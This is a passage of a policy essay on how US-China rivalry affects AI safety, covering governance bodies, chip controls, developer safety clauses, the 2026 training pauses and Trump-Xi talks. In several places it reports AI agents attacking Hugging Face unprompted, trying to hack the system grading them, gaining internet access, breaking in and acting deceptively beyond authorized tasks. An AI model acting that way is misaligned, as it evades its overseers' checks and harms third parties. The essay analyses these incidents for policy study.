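Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group makes the strongest argument that this competition improves safety. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, she argues that when Chinese models were far behind, Chinese officials could treat the dangers of the models themselves as a distant problem. But as the models approach the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns, especially in countries whose choice of AI will affect the global balance. Xi's speech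 in Shanghai, which gave the risks of AI a prominent place and called for an early warning system, fits her argument. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, though she doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by it.

Smaller states could also gain, because WAICO gives each member a vote. They had little part in designing the American and British institutes. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres told the conference, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

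Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see the same diplomacy as a way to gain influence and sell AI. When other countries adopt a country's rules, exporting becomes easier for its own companies and more expensive for foreign ones. They also argue that Chinese officials judge a model's safety mainly by whether it threatens the regime. CAICT's benchmark, for instance, covers "sensitive politics," such as territorial claims. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, also calls WAICO a way to steer developing countries toward Chinese technology, although she notes that China's earlier attempts to found such organizations mostly achieved little.

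China's behavior in private partly supports them. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* recounts that American officials came to talks in Geneva in 2024 ready to discuss frontier risks, but the Chinese side turned the conversation to export controls. Those talks took place two years before Xi's speech, though, and China's models and official guidance changed a good deal in between.

China is very probably seeking influence, but this doesn't rule out a race to the top. Competition can raise safety even when no one is public-spirited, and Airbus was seeking sales when it competed with Boeing. Wong and Fedasiuk's more damaging point is that China can collect the diplomatic rewards even if its efforts are mostly for show, which means a state can earn standing through speeches without spending money on precautions.

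*Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* cites more than a dozen participants in unofficial talks between China and the West who said that China's image as the more responsible power improved faster after Trump took office. Chinese developers were publishing few safety results at the time. China's reputation rose largely because the United States had stopped competing to be seen as responsible.

A country also has only a weak incentive to improve safety when no other country seriously competes with it to lead AI governance. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help shape global rules instead of leaving that to China. If it did, China might have to offer more than speeches to stay ahead. But their main concern is American influence and sales, and a second country competing for those could produce as much rhetoric as safety testing.

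### What the institutions have tested, published and stopped

The results so far come mostly from the older institutes.

| Body | Tests models itself | Main output | Can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Test results, methods and reports of flaws | No |
| American center | Yes, often before release | Private findings for developers, some public assessments | No |
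| International network | Through its members | Joint tests and guidance for evaluators | No |
| CnAISDA | No, but some members do | Meetings and revised company commitments | No |
| WAICO | No | A founding agreement | No |

The British and American institutes have found flaws that developers then fixed. In 2025, for example, the American center found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the same product's safeguards against biological misuse. These gains against serious risks came from cooperation between governments and companies, and neither institute needed a foreign rival to find the flaws.

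Rivalry has had more influence on what the American center publishes. The assessments described earlier all focused mainly on a Chinese model, while much of what the center learns about unreleased American models goes only to their developers and the government. Foreign governments can therefore read about DeepSeek's faults in detail but can't read most of what Washington knows about American companies' models. Secrecy is sensible when a report would help attackers, but it also prevents other countries from using the center's work to compare American and Chinese models fairly.

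The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model and make results comparable. This could help with incompatible tests, which are one reason no AI ranking yet works like the one for ships. But the guidance is only advice on measuring models, and doesn't define how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

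China's testing is growing, though neither of its new international bodies does the testing. Early in 2026, a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and China's main AI standards body set up a working group on safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Chinese government still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, and responsibility in the United States is split among several agencies, none of which clearly decides on releases.

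The US government is the only one known to have forced a frontier model offline, using export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. No summit, network or international organization has stopped or delayed a model.

### What partner states ask for

States compete for allies by offering what allies want, so the effect on safety depends partly on what smaller countries want. Most of those joining WAICO have no frontier developers and limited technical capacity. Veronika Blablová argues in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, that WAICO attracts them because it may give them AI capabilities. Xi promised developing countries training, seminars, cooperation centers and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. These are useful, and a warning system could save lives, but they don't make frontier AI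 safer.

Business was also a large part of the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, so Russell's complaint about Paris would apply there too. Buyers announced plans to spend a record 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion), up 25% from the year before, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

Joining a Chinese organization doesn't mean accepting Chinese rules. Vietnam and Kazakhstan both joined WAICO after writing AI laws that borrow from the EU's. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network that Britain coordinates. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. The Shanghai signing two months later made that out of date, but he also expected these countries to work with whichever power helped their own plans, and they seem to be doing that. He adds that many of them see value in both human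 rights safeguards and China's emphasis on the state.

A country in Kenya's position could use the rivalry to ask for more safety. It could request test results on every model that a foreign supplier offers its government, or ask for training so that its own staff could run such tests. Both powers could agree without giving up much, and a refusal would look bad. Blablová sees a similar opportunity for WAICO. Chinese models remain easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and an organization that encouraged strict testing of them could make AI safer in many countries. No member is known to have asked for such testing yet.

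Some smaller countries already care about testing for its own sake. Singapore's institute wrote guidance for the network on testing complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, and the French and Canadian institutes have also published advice. These are mostly rich countries with their own technical staff. Building that expertise elsewhere might create more demand for safety than another summit would.

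### Safety conditions within alliances

Allies could push each other toward safety more directly if countries that neglected it lost some of the benefits of cooperation. Shared testing shows little sign of this. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and exchange staff, and Britain made a similar agreement with Singapore that November. The partners share work because it saves effort and improves the results. They don't have to meet a safety standard to keep taking part, and the United States remained a member of the international network of AI safety institutes after it rescinded its order on safety reporting.

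In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups by their access to advanced American chips. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips almost freely. Most other countries faced limits, but data center operators there could buy more if they met strict security standards, including measures to protect models from theft. The rule came close to rewarding safety with access to chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

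The Emirati company G42 is a small example of how such conditions can work. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The deal was backed by assurances to the US and Emirati governments about the secure and responsible use of AI. In May G42 signed the Seoul commitments, and it later published one of the few safety frameworks from outside the United States, Europe and East Asia. It may have done so partly to reassure the US government, but the more obvious condition for getting American technology was giving up Chinese suppliers.

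Political loyalty has mattered more since then. In July 2026, MIT SMR Middle East reported that the United States had relaxed its chip restrictions on the Emirates "following support in Iran conflict." An ally that learns it can get chips by supporting the United States has less reason to improve its safeguards to get them.

China attaches no safety conditions to WAICO membership, and it can't attach any to models whose weights are already public. This may change for future models. Arcesati mentions media reports that, around the time of Xi's speech, Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's open models. She could not tell whether the officials were worried about dangerous AI or about foreigners acquiring Chinese technology. By late October there were new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

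## How rivalry works against safety, and how far

Rivalry between states lowers safety in four main ways. It provides an argument against regulation, it pushes AI into military and internal uses that no customer can inspect, it makes warnings about AI look like attacks on a competitor, and it gives developers a reason to relax their own rules. All four effects were present in autumn 2026. But the two leading American developers slowed down in the same months, so these pressures have limits.

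### China as an argument against regulation

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

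*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the *Global Times*, collects American politicians' reactions from Reuters and Axios. Trump said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He called people who warned about AI "very negative forces." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and that losing the American edge would be a "national security threat." Both men wanted some guardrails, but their priority was staying ahead.

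American companies use the argument more selectively. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an August essay in which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both described protecting the American lead as a matter of national security, while also asking for cooperation with China on safety. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and he wants to keep the limits on chip sales to China.

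Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice," which he sums up as "win first, tidy up later." The sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and the extra speed protects the country more than the rules would have. Abiri disputes all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This shows how small a lead can become, but American developers have still stayed a few months ahead.

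The second assumption is easier to test, because the cost of a rule can be estimated. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws like California's and New York's. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Even if the same work cost OpenAI $25 million, that would be at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected the company to spend on training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the outside audits and chip tracking that he expected safety campaigners to ask for next.

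Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered equal to a lead of one to two years. Adding 2% to the cost of training would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times and, by the same conversion, shorten the lead by three to six days. If the rules added 20%, ten times his estimate, the lead would shrink by one to two months, a serious loss when the lead is only three to seven months.

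Alexander's estimate applies to light rules. In November, Amodei proposed much heavier ones, including a power to block the training of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. A single six-week delay is about ten times as long as the delay Alexander estimated from light rules. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against disclosure and testing, but a much stronger one against a long pause by one country alone.

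Politicians have often cited rivalry with China to oppose safety rules, where the argument is weakest, and some of them have supported policies that would help China far more than such rules would. Alexander cites a projection that, without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to ten times, and one proposal for direct chip sales would cut it to about twice. Yet David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed both safety regulation and strict export controls. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington later let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed a few days could decide the race would probably not have allowed those sales. Alexander argues that safety rules might even protect the American lead, since guarding a model against escape also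 guards it against Chinese spies.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build AI far more intelligent than people. They see little public sign of such a goal, and no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable.

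So far, the argument has mainly stopped Congress from acting. California still legislated, and the Trump administration still tested models before their release.

### Uses that no customer can judge

Rewards for safety depend on buyers being able to compare products, but an army rarely publishes tests of its targeting software, and the people it might hit by mistake do not choose the supplier. The law often doesn't cover these uses either. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

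The US government has punished a supplier for insisting on limits. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, saying current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military the same day. OpenAI said its contract reflected similar principles, so the work didn't simply go to a less careful company. But other suppliers could see that objecting in public risked losing government business.

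Rivalry adds pressure on armies to automate, because a faster enemy leaves less time to think. Rendall and colleagues fear that automation could extend to nuclear launch decisions, especially in a weaker state that is losing ground. They cite as a precedent the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which could partly automate a retaliatory strike.

Armies have their own reasons to want safe AI, since a weapon that attacks its own side or ignores an order to stop is a bad weapon. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The harm a careful state avoids to itself is the benefit called h in the earlier example, and it doesn't depend on having customers. This incentive does much less to protect foreign civilians, or a country drawn into a war that two automated systems escalated.

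Companies also use their most capable models internally, often before anyone can buy them. These models write code and run experiments for the next generation, so using them sooner helps a developer stay ahead, and customers have no say in it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, not while the agents were working for a customer. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. A developer can't trust research done by AI that cheats on its tests, so it has a selfish reason to be careful.

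Other outsiders can partly take the customer's place. California's law makes large developers send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic has promised to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Amodei compares to bank supervisors working inside banks. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company has also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve later ones. Two weeks is not long to find out whether a model is trustworthy, but on-site evaluators could at least check whether the company kept to the wait.

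### Warnings that sound like attacks

Amodei's September essay warned about runaway AI and urged the United States to slow China's progress. Two replies from Beijing addressed the call to slow China but not his warning about swarms of agents. ABC News quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and the *Global Times* called his remarks a "Cold War playbook."

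Listeners can reasonably discount a rival's warning, but they can lose a lot of information by doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous flaw. A neutral tester raises the alarm 80% of the time if the flaw exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so its alarm raises the chance of a flaw to 67%. A rival government gains from the accusation, so it raises the alarm 90% of the time if the flaw exists and 60% of the time if it doesn't. Its alarm raises the chance to only 27%, so a listener who reasons correctly will often ignore the rival even when it is right.

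Rivalry also gives developers more reason not to admit failures. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that a developer that reports a failure helps everyone else but bears the consequences itself, and may show attackers where it is weak. A foreign government can then use the report against the developer's country. Chen's article, which criticized Washington's attitude to China, cited information that Anthropic and OpenAI had published voluntarily. Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its models, and OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability.

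But a government that scorns a warning in public may still take it seriously. Twelve days after the foreign ministry's statement, China agreed to a dialogue with the United States on AI risks. In between, its former ambassador in Washington, Cui Tiankai, spoke of "a growing need, for cooperation." Z.ai and Moonshot also became more careful about hacking after American and British officials criticized their safeguards, though the criticism may not have been the reason. A rival has the strongest motive to look for flaws, and developers can check privately whether it has found one. The greater damage may be among customers and voters, who usually can't check.

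### Rules that loosen when a rival is careless

Several developers have written their competitors' behavior into their own safety rules. If rivals are less careful, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements." Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." Meta's 2025 framework would stop development of a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which leaves out dangers that other models already make possible. DeepSeek's tiers are based on the same idea.

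None of these clauses mentions a country, but rivalry between states makes it harder to avoid triggering them. California can fine a careless developer based there, and other American companies can lobby for a law that binds it. They can do little about a careless developer in Hangzhou, and Chinese companies have the same problem with one in San Francisco.

The reasoning behind the clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse, and withholding a model that adds little danger may leave defenders without a useful tool. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's if it relaxed its requirements. This prevents an unchecked decline in safeguards, although it lets the least careful company decide how far the others may lower theirs.

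The reasoning fails for loss of control. A second hacking tool adds little for an attacker who already has the first, but a second AI system that might escape adds a separate risk. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%, so a developer that relaxes its rules because its rival's system might escape nearly doubles the chance of an escape. Release rules could therefore consider rivals' systems when assessing misuse but not when assessing loss of control.

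### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always push safety down, since OpenAI, a leading developer, paused some of its work twice within two months while its rivals carried on. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access.

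OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, according to Reuters. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the decision delayed its next flagship by a few weeks.

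*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation for postponing Anthropic's next main training run by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. OpenAI had acted after accidents and bad test results, but Amodei said no particular incident prompted Anthropic's decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had raised $81 billion on the stock market on November 19, 11 days before it announced the delay. The delay therefore risked disappointing new shareholders, but the company had plenty of money to fund it.

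Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, six weeks would use up between a fifth and almost half of a lead of three to seven months.

Rivalry with China probably kept Anthropic's delay short. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Rivalry probably also made it more urgent to secure the weights, since a rival state has both the motive and the means to steal them. Rivalry can thus strengthen a safeguard, but this is not a race to the top. Anthropic gains by keeping its model from the rival, but Chinese companies don't lose customers because Anthropic has better security.

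The lead may also have made the delay possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and so lets the leader spend time on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that nothing forces a government or company to use its lead this way. In autumn 2026 two companies did use some of the lead for safety, though only weeks at a time.

Amodei credits competition for staff with much of the race to the top among companies. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. This may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic care about how their employees judge their safety. Competition for staff works far less well between countries, because few researchers choose between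 jobs in San Francisco and Beijing as easily as between two jobs in San Francisco.

Competition with China limited how long the two companies were willing to wait. There is no sign that a safer Chinese model, or fear of one, caused any of these delays.

### Why a state may want its rival to be safe

A state can benefit from its rival's safety measures even if no customer rewards them. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks keep a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code, so a rogue officer or a thief can't use it. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install its own.

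The United States did not want to help the Soviet military, but an unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed an American city. A lock would prevent such a launch without making Soviet missiles fly farther or hit harder. The Soviet Union did develop locks, although it had its own reasons to keep control of its weapons, and it is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed. When China asked for information about the locks in the 1990s, however, the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would reveal too much about weapon design.

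The same reasoning applies to AI, because loss of control is a shared hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 40% chance of deploying very powerful AI first, and that its AI would then have a 10% chance of causing a disaster for both sides. The rival's AI therefore adds a 4% chance of disaster. Sharing a safety technique might cut the 10% to 5% but raise the 40% to 41%. The added risk would fall to about 2%, and sharing would be worthwhile if a disaster would be more than about half as bad as winning would be good. If sharing raised the rival's chance of being first from 40% to 50% instead, it would be worthwhile only if a disaster would be almost seven times as bad as winning would be good.

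It therefore matters how much a safety technique also improves a model's capabilities. Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Tests of whether a model resists shutdown probably fit that description. Other methods are harder to separate from capability. Training on human feedback, for instance, grew partly out of safety research and then made chatbots much more useful. A nuclear lock is unusual because it does almost nothing except prevent accidents and misuse.

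Zhang and Du apply this reasoning to cyberattacks by AI agents, which can spread through third countries and through software that both the United States and China use. They argue that the United States has a security interest in working with China to contain such incidents, and that it could do so without trusting China, sharing its own best models or slowing down. Their proposal is modest enough that each side could accept it while still trying to win.

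### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments took a first step in that direction during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The governments had already agreed in May to hold such a dialogue, so the channel was the newer part. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two sides also planned a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

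The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. More seriously, neither side has said what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. If one of OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese server, Washington might regard it as a company's mistake and Beijing as an attack. The channel between the two governments would be most useful then, but only if both had agreed beforehand to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

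Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum" guardrails in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC the two had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's understanding with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's statement in an interview doesn't bind either country, and its wording could allow an officer just five seconds to approve a list of targets.

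Trump and Xi disagreed on how much to regulate AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over chips. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could strain relations again.

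The announced results of the two meetings include no limit on AI capabilities, no common safety test and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. They also provide no way to check what either side's developers are doing, which a joint pause would need. The leaders did at least meet the lower standard that Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University set before the September summit. She told the Associated Press that they only had to create political space "by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries."

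The dialogue could also weaken one cause of corner-cutting. Sheehan argues that when leaders know nothing about the other side's safeguards, they assume it has none and is racing recklessly. In regular talks, officials can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger, even without trusting them. But they would need evidence from inside the companies to find out whether Chinese or American developers have acted on that danger, and neither government has announced a plan to share such evidence.
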